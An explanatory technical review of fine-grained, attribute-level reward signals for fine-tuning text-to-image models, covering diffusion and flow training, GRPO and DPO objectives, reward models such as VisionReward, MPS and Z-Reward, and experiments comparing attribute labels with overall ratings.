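# Fine-grained reward signals for training text-to-image generative models

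## How rewards train an image model, and what makes a reward fine-grained

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which is called pretraining. Many then train it further on judgements of its own output. Each picture receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce pictures that score higher. A coarse reward rests on one overall judgement, such as a thumbs up or a vote for one picture over another. A fine-grained reward combines judgements of separate attributes, such as the number of objects, their colours, or whether the hands look human.

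Researchers are interested in attributes because an image model's typical failure is an attractive picture that gets a detail wrong, such as showing five cups when the prompt specified four. An overall score can indicate that there is a problem, but not that the problem is the number of cups.

### From noise to image, and what pretraining leaves wrong

Most current image models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. In the flow scheme that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, build on, pretraining blends a real image x_0 with random noise x_1 in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

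x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

The network takes the blend and the caption as input and learns to predict the direction from image to noise, x_1 − x_0. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction backwards in a few dozen small denoising steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that many of these experiments use, takes 40 steps by default. Diffusion models work in much the same way but add noise differently. Some other generators build the image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence.

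The pretraining loss measures prediction error over the whole image and has no separate term for the number of objects. A picture with one cup too many can otherwise be close to the training data.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report the resulting gap in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, with accuracy over 80% on single-object prompts but often under 50% on prompts with several objects. These figures come from benchmarks such as GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. To find the cause, they trained small diffusion models on rendered scenes of spheres and cubes, controlling exactly what the training set contained. When there was little data, crowded scenes lowered accuracy more than rare concepts did, and counting was affected most. They also withheld particular combinations, so that a model might see red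 spheres and groups of seven but never seven red spheres. The more combinations they withheld, the worse the models did on the missing ones. Real captions cover only a small part of all possible combinations, so any pretrained model can be expected to fail on some of the rest.

The 50% figure is out of date for the best models. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives its model a GenEval score of 0.87 before any reinforcement learning, though only 0.76 on position. But the same weak spots remain. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image models and found that counting, unusual pairings of objects and attributes, people, and legible text were difficult for strong and weak models alike.

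An image model's ability to count can drop sharply as the number in the prompt grows. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) held the starting noise fixed and changed only that number. They tested five open models on prompts for two to eight objects and found that, in pairs where the count changed, the larger number produced more objects 80 to 99% of the time. Past ten, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a median of roughly four to eight objects whatever the prompt specified, while Qwen-Image roughly followed the requested number up to twenty-five. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that the starting noise determines the layout before the number in the prompt can influence it. Yue and Vance's results partly support this. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was prompted for large numbers of objects, the noise fixed the composition,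 but the count still changed with the prompt, in no consistent direction.

Training on clean data does not solve the problem either. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. The model still drew the wrong number of fingers in about 11 to 16% of images, depending on the sampling method, and standard measures of image quality tracked these errors poorly. Researchers have not settled why a model draws something absent from its training data. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) proposes that the network learns a smoothed version of separate clusters of images, so some samples fall between them.

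### Reward models and four ways to use them

A reward model is a trained model that predicts how people would score an image for a given prompt. The usual training data are pairs: two images for the same prompt, and a person's choice between them. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the probability that image A beats image B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r is the reward and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices people actually made become likely. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained such a model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare two pictures without knowing which models made them. Even at that scale they found it largely blind to matters that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested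 object is present.

Rewards can come from sources other than a model of human taste. For example, an object detector can count cups, and a vision-language model (which takes in images and text and outputs text) can answer yes or no to "is the bowl blue?". The judge is whatever decides whether an image satisfies a criterion.

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n selection, which samples n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried a variant that generated 16 images per prompt and kept the best 4. In 46% of comparisons with randomly chosen images, at least seven of nine raters judged the selected set closer to the prompt. Image quality did not suffer. The drawbacks are that every request requires generating many images and the model itself does not improve.

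Developers can instead fine-tune the model on selected images, so that it produces good images more often by itself. Lee and colleagues weighted each generated image in the training loss in proportion to its reward, rather than applying a cut-off. They also trained on ordinary pretraining images to keep the model's pictures looking natural.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of preferred and rejected images, and runs no reward model during training. Let e_win and e_lose be the model's prediction errors on noised versions of the two images, and let e′_win and e′_lose be the same errors for a frozen copy of the original model. The loss in the Qwen-Image report is then

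loss = −log σ( −β [ (e_win − e_lose) − (e′_win − e′_lose) ] )

where β is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the trained model gets better at predicting the preferred image relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. *Lens* (2026), the report on another image model, describes such methods as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating fresh images and learning from their scores.

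Most work on fine-grained rewards uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that was first developed for language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath. GRPO can also be combined with other training methods. Qwen-Image was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO, and reinforcement learning raised its GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91.

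### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO samples a group of G images for one prompt, scores each, and compares every score with the rest of the group. The result is the advantage of image i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes the steps that led to an image more likely if the image's reward is above the group's mean (a positive advantage) and less likely if it is below (a negative advantage).

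The full objective, which training tries to maximize, is an average over all images and all denoising steps of

min( ρA_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β·KL

Here ρ is the probability of a denoising step under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated the images. When the advantage is positive, raising ρ raises the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Clipping removes any further gain, which limits how far a single batch can move the model. These probabilities exist only if sampling is random, but a flow model's ordinary sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so Liu and colleagues add a little fresh noise at every step.

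The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from that of the original model. For a flow model, it is the squared difference between the two models' predicted directions, multiplied by a known factor. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so raising it keeps the model closer to the original but leaves less room to increase the reward. The penalty is mainly meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the images get no better or get worse.

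Only differences in reward within a group matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every image for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged. *CANDOR* (2026), a method for training image models without labels, starts from this fact. It also notes that the Flow-GRPO code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of the group, which changes the size of the update but not the ranking within a group. If all the images in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, even if all its images are poor. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this last point about language models, and the same arithmetic applies to images.

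Ban and colleagues train with DiffusionNFT, an online alternative to GRPO that steers the model towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones without differentiating through the sampling process. Like GRPO, it uses rewards relative to a group.

### Coarse and fine-grained feedback

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition here. Coarse feedback gives an image one overall score, s. Fine-grained feedback gives it M scores, s^1 to s^M, each for one aspect of quality, such as photorealism, distortion, or whether the image shows the actions named in the prompt. The distinction depends on the number of scores, not their precision, so a single overall rating from 0 to 100 is coarse, while two yes-or-no answers about count and colour are fine-grained.

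Aggregation combines the M scores into the single number that most training methods need. It can be a simple average or, in the design that Collins and colleagues test, a second small model that learns how much each attribute matters to people.

Researchers use "fine-grained" for three different kinds of detail, and it helps to keep them apart:

- *What* is judged: the attributes. The cups are the right colour, but there are three of them.
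- *Where* the fault lies: a region of the image. The handle of the left-hand cup has melted into the table.
- *When* the fault arose: a point in the denoising process. The early steps put the cups on the wrong side, and no later step could move them.

The question of "when" arises because ordinary GRPO scores only the finished image and applies the same advantage to every step. Liu, He and Li (2026) object in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that early steps settle the overall structure and late ones refine the detail, so giving every step the same credit obscures their different contributions. Their survey covers many schemes for scoring individual steps. A reward can be detailed about attributes, regions or steps without being detailed about the other two. For example, a checklist of attributes applies to the finished image as a whole and doesn't single out any region or step. Attributes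 are the main subject here.

### Two red cups and a blue bowl

Images generated from the prompt "two red cups left of a blue bowl" can be judged on four criteria: the number of cups, their colour, the bowl's colour, and the cups' position relative to the bowl. In this example, the model generates four images, none of which has the cups to the left of the bowl.

| Image | Two cups | Cups red | Bowl blue | Cups on the left | All-or-nothing reward | Mean of criteria | Advantage from the mean |
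|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0.75 | +1.41 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0 | 0.25 | −1.41 |

An all-or-nothing reward pays 1 only if all four criteria hold. Every image gets 0, the group has no spread, and the model learns nothing from it. (The advantage formula would even divide zero by zero. In practice the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, and the advantages come out as zero.)

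The mean of the criteria works better as the reward. The four rewards average 0.5 with a population standard deviation of about 0.177, so image A is 0.25 / 0.177 = 1.41 standard deviations above the mean and image D is equally far below it. (With the sample standard deviation, the values are ±1.22.) Training now makes pictures like A more likely and pictures like D less likely, which favours the right number of cups and the right cup colour.

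Training reinforces image A as a whole, including its wrong layout. It does not push the model towards the right position, because all four images score zero on position and so that criterion adds nothing to the differences within the group. Giving position ten times the weight of the other criteria would leave the advantages exactly the same.

The model can learn about position only if at least one image in the group gets it right. If the model gets position right 5% of the time, the probability that a group contains such an image is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, for a group of four, and about 71% for a group of 24. If the model never gets it right, a larger group doesn't help. So partial credit lets the model learn from a group that would otherwise have been wasted, but it cannot teach an attribute on which all the samples fail equally.

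Images B and C both end up with an advantage of zero, although one has a bowl of the wrong colour and the other has the wrong number of cups. The judge's scores distinguished these faults, but averaging the scores removed the distinction.

### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2023 set the direction. The models they trained are now far behind current ones, but the papers explain why people expected fine-grained rewards to work for images.

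Lee and colleagues showed that human feedback could improve an image model. They generated about 27,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from simple prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds, and labellers marked each image good or bad. Labellers accepted only 34% of the images for counting prompts, compared with 70% for colour prompts. Lee and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the labels and used its scores to fine-tune the image model. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of nine raters found the fine-tuned model's images closer to the prompt than the original's.

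The training also lowered image quality slightly, and some pictures came out oversaturated or with duplicated objects. The labels could not have caught these faults, because labellers judged only whether an image matched its prompt, and could only mark it good or bad. A "bad" label for "two green dogs in a city" might mean that the number, the colour or the city was wrong. Lee and colleagues proposed asking labellers about a wider set of faults, such as unnatural colours and impossible anatomy.

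In the same year, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar approach to text in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators marked which parts of a long answer were irrelevant, which were false, and what was missing. The researchers trained one reward model per type of error and compared the result with training on ordinary preferences between whole answers. The model trained on fine-grained rewards made fewer errors of fact and relevance and gave more complete answers. Raters modestly favored it on overall quality, preferring it in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, with the rest tied. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per example, but annotators agreed with each other more on the fine-grained kind. The reward model for completeness picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2%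 for the overall preference model on its own task.

This was encouraging, but it does not carry over fully to images. Wu and colleagues changed two things together: what the reward measured, and how precisely it located the fault. Their other experiment, on toxic language, measured only one attribute, so its gain came entirely from location. Scoring each sentence separately cut toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the whole text received one score. A language model writes from left to right, so knowing where a fault lies means knowing when it arose. This is not true of most image generators, because a diffusion model reworks the whole picture at every step. A checklist of attributes for a finished image therefore uses only part of what worked for text.

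Collins and colleagues cite these text results to support their hypothesis that reward models capture people's image preferences better when trained on fine-grained feedback than on coarse feedback, especially when there are few labelled examples.

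## Reward models built on a fixed list of attributes

The most direct way to collect fine-grained feedback is to judge every image on the same list of attributes, whatever the prompt. Annotators then need only one set of definitions, and a model can learn to predict their answers. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a reward model from Tsinghua University and Z.AI, uses one of the longest such lists. For images, it has 61 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 18 sub-dimensions under five dimensions: prompt alignment, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion.

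### From 61 answers to one score

Each sub-dimension starts as a scale. For hands, an annotator chooses between perfect, mostly correct, minor errors, obvious errors, serious errors, and no hands in the picture. Xu and colleagues then turn the scale into four yes-or-no questions, each marking a threshold: whether the hands are perfect, whether they are essentially correct, whether they avoid obvious errors, and whether they avoid serious ones. For hands with minor errors, the answer is no to the first two questions and yes to the last two.

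Trained annotators labelled 48,000 images in this way, producing about 3 million answers. The version of *VisionReward* published at AAAI 2026 reports 89.29% consistency in the annotators' yes-or-no answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned CogVLM2, an open vision-language model, to answer the questions. Most images are ordinary in most respects, so a model could do well on many questions by always giving the more common answer. To prevent this, they sampled roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers for each question. The resulting training set had only 97,680 questions about 40,743 images. To judge whether an image shows what the prompt describes, they instead used VQAScore, an existing method that queries another vision-language model about the match.

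The second stage turns the answers into a score. Let x_i be 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_N x_N

The weights come from pairs of images between which people have already chosen. If Δx_i is image A's answer minus image B's answer, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

p = σ( w_1 Δx_1 + … + w_N Δx_N )

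and training minimizes

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they chose B. This is logistic regression. It is also the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward restricted to a weighted sum of answers.

Suppose the list had only three questions, with these invented weights: does the image match the prompt (2.0), are the hands free of serious errors (0.5), and are the colours bright (0.3)? The prompt is "a violinist in a rainy street". Image A matches it and has bright colours but a mangled hand, so it scores 2.3. Image B matches it and has good hands but dull colours, so it scores 2.5. The predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(−0.2), or 45%. If people chose A, training with a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight on hands to 0.445 and raises the weight on colour to 0.355. The weight on matching the prompt stays at 2.0 because both images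 got the same answer to that question.

Xu and colleagues fitted the real weights on 44,000 pairs, though they needed far fewer. They had only about sixty numbers to learn, so 200 pairs were enough to reach 77.6% accuracy on a standard test, and accuracy levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000 pairs.

### Does a longer list predict people's choices better?

Xu and colleagues compare several reward models by preference accuracy, the share of image pairs in which a model picks the same image as people did. Guessing gives 50%. They use two tests. HPDv2 is a public collection of human choices that also supplied 24,000 of the pairs used to fit VisionReward's weights. MonetBench, their own test, has 500 image pairs generated by SDXL, an open diffusion model.

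| Reward model | What it judges | HPDv2 | MonetBench, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | three attributes and an overall score | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| HPSv2 | overall preference | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| VisionReward | 61 questions | 81.7 | 59.5 |
| PickScore | overall preference | 79.8 | 57.6 |
| ImageReward | overall preference | 74.0 | 56.5 |
| VQAScore | match with the prompt | 69.7 | 56.5 |

VisionReward scores below HPSv2, a single-score model, on the first test and leads on the second. But its lead over PickScore on MonetBench is at most ten pairs, and every model there scores fairly close to chance, probably because images from the same generator are hard to tell apart. These results do not establish that a long list of attributes predicts image preferences better than one overall score. VisionReward's clear lead is on six-second videos, where it scores 72.1% and the next best model scores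 62.5%.

Accuracy does rise with the number of questions. In the preprint, it goes from 59.3% on HPDv2 with two questions to 68.6% with four, 72.5% with eight, 75.8% with 16, 78.9% with 32 and 81.7% with the full list. (The published version has a chart with the same trend, but labels the test as GenAI-Bench, which it otherwise uses for video.)

This is weaker evidence for granularity than it looks, because adding questions widens what the reward covers as well as making it more detailed. A list of two questions judges only two things about the image, rather than judging the whole image coarsely. VQAScore alone, with its one question about the prompt, beats the four-question version. Isolating the effect of granularity would require training an overall score and a list of attributes on the same images and comparing them.

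*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected choices on 918,315 image pairs, with separate judgements of aesthetics, detail, prompt alignment and overall quality. Its model, MPS, builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Each attribute has its own set of words, such as "hands", "limbs" and "texture" for detail. A mask hides the parts of the prompt unrelated to those words, so the same network can give a different score for each attribute.

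| Accuracy on their test pairs | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attribute mask | 74.11 | 71.83 | 73.02 | 58.79 |
| With the attribute mask | 74.24 | 83.86 | 83.87 | 85.18 |
| Separate model for each attribute | 73.51 | 80.54 | 79.68 | 76.81 |

The mask hardly changes how well the model predicts the overall choice, but it greatly improves predictions about detail, where the model without it does little better than guessing. An overall score can therefore capture most of what decides a vote and still be nearly useless for telling which picture has the better hands. One shared model that learned the attributes together also beat four separate models in every column.

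### What the answers can diagnose

Even if attribute scores add little to the prediction of overall choices, they can show what people trade away when they choose. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices by users of a web application, and compared the answers for the chosen and rejected images in each of the 18 sub-dimensions. They then trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic with DPO and compared its images before and after training.

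Both the choices and the trained model were uneven across attributes. The preprint describes the trained model as over-optimized on attributes such as aesthetics, but somewhat less safe and worse at human bodies. This happens because, when an attractive picture with a bad hand beats a plain one with a good hand, DPO treats the whole attractive picture, including the hand, as the better example. Xu and colleagues address this by training only on pairs in which the preferred image is at least as good on every dimension.

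The diagnosis depends on VisionReward's accuracy, though, which is poor for hands. On held-out images, it was right about whether hands were "essentially correct" 25.84% of the time and about whether they avoided obvious errors 37.98% of the time, both worse than random guessing.

### Reading the weights

Another attraction of a weighted list is that anyone can look up what the reward favours. These are some of the questions in VisionReward, with the correlation between each answer and people's preferences, and the weight that the regression gave it:

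| Question | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Is it not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Is it not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Does it avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Does it avoid being blurry? | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
| Do the hands avoid serious errors? | 0.048 | 0 |

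The weights of all the other questions add up to about 2.24, which is less than the weight of the prompt question alone. Another 27 questions have zero weight.

The two correlations are almost the same, so the twentyfold difference in weight doesn't show that people care twenty times as much about the prompt as about fragmented images. Blurry, coarse and fragmented images tend to be the same images, so the regression can split the weight among several questions or put it all on one. Only one question covers the prompt, so its weight isn't split. Scale may matter too, because VQAScore normally produces a fraction rather than a yes or no, and a feature that varies less needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

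Overlap between the questions also made some weights negative, so a good answer would have lowered an image's score. Xu and colleagues set those weights to zero and refitted the rest, repeating this until the weights settled. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to an attribute. People clearly do mind very coarse details, for example, but other questions already account for that.

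Human ratings overlap in a similar way. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six attributes and overall. The overall rating correlated most with aesthetics, and strongly with every other attribute except whether the requested objects were present. Some of this may be a halo effect, since one person gave all seven ratings for a pair and may have rated a favourite higher on everything. GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes correlated much less with each other. It may have judged the attributes more independently, but noise in its ratings would also lower these correlations, and its agreement with people was modest (correlations of 0.34 to 0.50 on individual attributes).

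VisionReward's list covers how a picture looks in much more detail than how well it matches the prompt. It has 25 questions about fidelity and 13 about composition, but only one about the prompt. For "two red cups left of a blue bowl", that one answer has to account for a missing cup, a green bowl and a wrong layout.

### Questions that do not fit every picture

Some attributes do not apply to every image. A landscape, for example, may have no hands to judge, so VisionReward includes questions about whether a body, face or hands are present, and skips the related questions if they are not. Parthasarathy and colleagues gave raters a "not relevant" option. Raters often chose it for style, because few prompts named one, and for artifacts, when neither image had any.

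Skipping a question still affects the score. In the published formula, a yes adds points and a no adds nothing, so skipping a question has the same effect as answering no. A picture without people would score as if it had badly drawn people. The preprint instead counts a no as −1, which puts a skipped question halfway between a yes and a no. Neither convention is clearly right for comparing an image that shows hands with one that hides them.

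A harder problem is that the best attributes for a picture can depend on its purpose. VisionReward gives every prompt the same weights, which favour images that are bright, rich, varied and full. Someone who wants a minimalist poster of a dark, deserted street wants none of these qualities. Under the published weights, such a poster could score up to 1.05 points lower than a bright, busy picture on those questions alone, a large gap given that matching the prompt is worth at most 2.354 points. Adding attributes to the list would not help, because the weights would still be the same for every prompt.

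### When extra detail lowers the score

Even a reward for a single attribute can go wrong if the judge measures something slightly different from that attribute. Ba, Zhang and colleagues found this problem with prompt alignment in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025). Reward models built on CLIP and on BLIP, a similar network, tended to score a plain image that covers the prompt higher than a more attractive one with additional detail.

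Their explanation starts from how CLIP scores a match, which is by the similarity between its representations of the image and the text. They approximate this as

score ≈ S / √(T × V)

where S is the information that image and text share, T is all the information in the text, and V is all the information in the image. Detail that the prompt never mentioned increases V but not S. To take invented numbers, if S and T are both 4 and V is 9, the score is 0.67. If more background and texture raise V to 16, the score drops to 0.50, although the image shows everything it showed before.

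To test this, they had a language model enrich the prompts, generated new images from them, and scored those images against the original short prompts. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, while a separate aesthetic score rose. Scores from models trained on human preferences fell much less; PickScore, for example, went from 22.03 to 22.01. Some of the drop may also reflect a worse match to the original prompt, since enriching a prompt can lead the image away from it.

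Their replacement has two parts. The first, called the ICT score, measures whether the image contains what the text describes. Its training labels use CLIP similarity only up to a threshold θ:

C = min( CLIP similarity / θ, 1 )

Beyond the threshold, an image counts as a full match, and extra detail does not lower the match score. The second part, the HP score, measures the image's quality without using the prompt. Multiplying the two parts gives, in effect, a reward with two attributes.

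Ba and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.84% for their model, compared with 79.04% for PickScore. The comparison is biased toward their model because, in two of the three kinds of test pair, they assumed that the image from the enriched prompt was better, and they trained the model on labels based on the same assumption. It scored 100% on both kinds. On the pairs that people had judged, it scored 66.42% and PickScore scored 74.80%.

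The better evidence for the combined reward comes from training. Ten annotators compared two models' images for 300 prompts, and preferred those from the model trained on the combined reward to those from the model trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time. Training on PickScore also lowered the GenEval colour score from 0.80 to 0.74. So the combined reward seems better to train on than PickScore, even though it is worse at predicting ordinary choices between images.

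### Shorter lists and finer scales

More recent reward models have mostly kept the fixed list but shortened it. *OneReward* (2025), a model for image editing, handles several attributes with one network. It puts the attribute's name into the query and trains on the best and worst of four candidates for that attribute. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adds small trainable modules to an existing vision-language model so it can judge images from several perspectives.

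The most thorough recent example is *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a reward model from Alibaba that uses just four attributes: prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Annotators score each attribute from 1 to 5, with 15 to 20 example images for every level. They then compare images for the same prompt that have the same score, and raise or lower scores by half a point where they see a difference.

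A teacher model with 27 billion parameters reasons about the image in words and then assigns a probability to each possible score. The reward is the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities. Averaging preserves small differences between images, since images worth 3.8 and 4.2 would both get a 4 if the model had to give a whole number. A student model with 9 billion parameters learns to produce the same probabilities without the reasoning, which cuts the output from about 750 tokens to one.

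The teacher agrees with the annotators on 89.6% of pairs and the student on 88.6%. These figures aren't comparable with VisionReward's 81.7%, because the test uses Jin and colleagues' own images and scoring guidelines. Before training, the larger model agreed with the annotators on 74.4% of all pairs and on 95.4% of those where the human scores differed by more than half a point, so training helped it mainly on pairs with closer scores.

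Jin and colleagues also used the student to train an image model. On 400 prompts, annotators preferred the trained model's images to those it made before this training, with wins exceeding losses by 41.3% of all comparisons. During training, realism and aesthetics improved quickly, while prompt alignment and physical plausibility improved more slowly. The experiment shows that a four-attribute reward can produce pictures people like better, but not how much of the gain came from having four attributes, because it did not include a comparison with a model trained on a single overall score.

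Ban and colleagues (October 2026) score general visual quality with overall preference models rather than dividing taste into attributes. They add separate scores for whether the requested content is present and whether the image contains anything unwanted.

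## When attribute labels beat a single label: known and unknown attributes

To find out whether attribute labels are worth collecting, researchers have to train two reward models on the same images, one with attribute labels and one with only an overall score. Collins and colleagues made this comparison twice. The model trained on overall scores was better at predicting real human ratings, but the model trained on attribute labels was better at predicting an artificial rating that the team had built from three known attributes.

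### A reward model with a bottleneck

Their fine-grained reward model is a concept bottleneck model, a design described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In one of that paper's examples, a first stage predicts named concepts, such as bone spurs, from a medical image, and a second stage predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone.

For an image and prompt x, the two stages are

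(s^1, …, s^M) = f(x)

s = g(s^1, …, s^M)

Here f is a small neural network with one output for each of M attributes, and g is a logistic regression that turns those outputs into a probability that the image is good. Collins and colleagues trained f on the attribute labels, then fitted g to the overall labels. The VisionReward model of Xu and colleagues uses the same two stages with a much longer list of attributes.

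The coarse model was the same kind of network, but it predicted the overall label directly. Both models took embeddings of the image and the prompt as input. These embeddings are lists of numbers computed by frozen, pretrained networks.

The fine-grained model also needed the overall labels for its second stage, so it had every label the coarse model had, plus up to twelve more per image. It could still do worse, because it could use the image only through its predicted attributes.

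### Predicting real human ratings

The first experiment used about 5,000 images and their ratings from *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024), with four images for each of 1,338 prompts. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4, three judging it as a phone background, three as a picture for a presentation and three as a T-shirt graphic. Collins and colleagues averaged the nine ratings, split the images into good and bad at a threshold, and trained on half of the prompts.

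Automatic methods labelled the attributes of the training images. PaLI, a vision-language model from Google, answered yes-or-no questions about eight aspects of image quality: whether the image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. Four more labels, for prompt alignment, came from VQ², a method that turns a prompt into questions and estimates the probability that the answer to each is yes. For the prompt "a green dog to the left of a river", the questions might be whether there is a dog, whether it is green and whether it is left of the river. The researchers sorted these questions into four types: objects, descriptions, actions and relations. If a prompt produced no question of one type, they counted the image as aligned on that type.

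Accuracy here is ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. The coarse model did better than the fine-grained models trained on the same number of images, and also better at the same cost, assuming every label costs the same. Among the fine-grained models, those with both quality and alignment attributes did better than those with quality attributes alone, and the second stage put most of its weight on alignment.

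Collins and colleagues also used best-of-n selection to test whether the models could pick better images. They generated new images for the test prompts, scored them with the coarse model and the twelve-attribute model, and kept 194 pairs on which the two models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. Separate tasks covered overall preference and each of the eight quality attributes, such as brightness.

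| Question | Coarse model's choice (%) | Fine-grained model's choice (%) | Unsure (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25.6 | 24.9 | 49.5 | 52.7 |
| Distorted | 36.9 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 56.1 |
| Bright | 30.2 | 26.1 | 43.6 | 18.4 |
| Captivating | 18.4 | 19.1 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| Photorealistic | 31.1 | 31.4 | 37.5 | 19.4 |
| Chaotic | 13.7 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 24.1 |
| Visually compelling | 20.6 | 15.8 | 63.6 | 16.2 |
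| Disturbing | 8.2 | 8.6 | 83.2 | 19.2 |
| Funny | 0.5 | 0.9 | 98.6 | 12.8 |

The two models effectively tied on overall preference. Three people judged each of 194 pairs, so the gap of 0.7 percentage points comes to about four votes out of 582. These were the pairs on which the models disagreed most, so a random sample would probably have shown even less difference. The coarse model was better at predicting ratings, but the judges did not notice it being better at choosing new pictures.

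### What an attribute label costs

The times in the table contradict the assumption that every label takes equally long. Judging distortion took longer than making an overall judgement, while judging most other attributes took about a third as long. All eight attributes together took 186 seconds, which is 3.5 times as long as one overall judgement, not eight times as the assumption implies. Correcting for this doesn't change the outcome of the first experiment, because the fine-grained model did worse even when the time for the extra labels was ignored.

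The form of the question can also affect how long annotation takes. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. But *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found no such clear gap. Its annotators' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for rating a painting and from 21 to 28 seconds for comparing a pair. Timing a pilot is therefore a better basis for a budget than using another study's figures.

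Asking for several attribute labels has drawbacks besides the extra time. In the pilot for *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of judgements about generated pictures of public spaces, participants found it hard to judge six criteria at once. The rating controls also took up room on the screen, which made the pictures smaller and their details harder to see. The researchers switched to showing three randomly chosen criteria per comparison.

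### When the attributes are known

In their second experiment, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a decision tree. It checked whether PaLI had labelled an image photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic, and output "good" or "bad". They used the same images but no longer gave the models the prompts.

They compared a coarse model trained on the tree's output with three fine-grained models:

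- The model trained on the tree's three attributes did better than the coarse model.
- Adding the remaining quality attributes to those three made little further difference.
- The model trained only on attributes outside the tree did far worse.

Labels for the correct attributes help because they show why an image is bad. Suppose an image is good only if it is photorealistic, compelling and not chaotic, and each of these holds independently for half of the images. Out of 800 images, 100 are good and 700 are bad. The bad images fail in seven different combinations, but the coarse model is trained with the same label for all of them. The fine-grained model is trained on 400 positive and 400 negative examples of each attribute. Once it can recognize the three attributes, its second stage only has to learn three weights and a threshold.

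The wrong attributes hurt because a bottleneck can pass on only what its attributes carry. If a is a combination of yes-or-no attribute values, the best accuracy that any second stage can reach is

Σ_a P(a) × max( P(good | a), P(bad | a) )

For example, suppose people look at 100 pictures of cups and call a picture good only if both the number and the colour are right. The colour is right in 60 pictures, and 40 of those also have the right number. A model that uses only the colour does best by calling all 60 good. It then classifies 40 good pictures and 40 bad ones correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. More pictures of the same kind would not raise that figure. A coarse model does not have this limit, because it can learn to recognize the number from the image.

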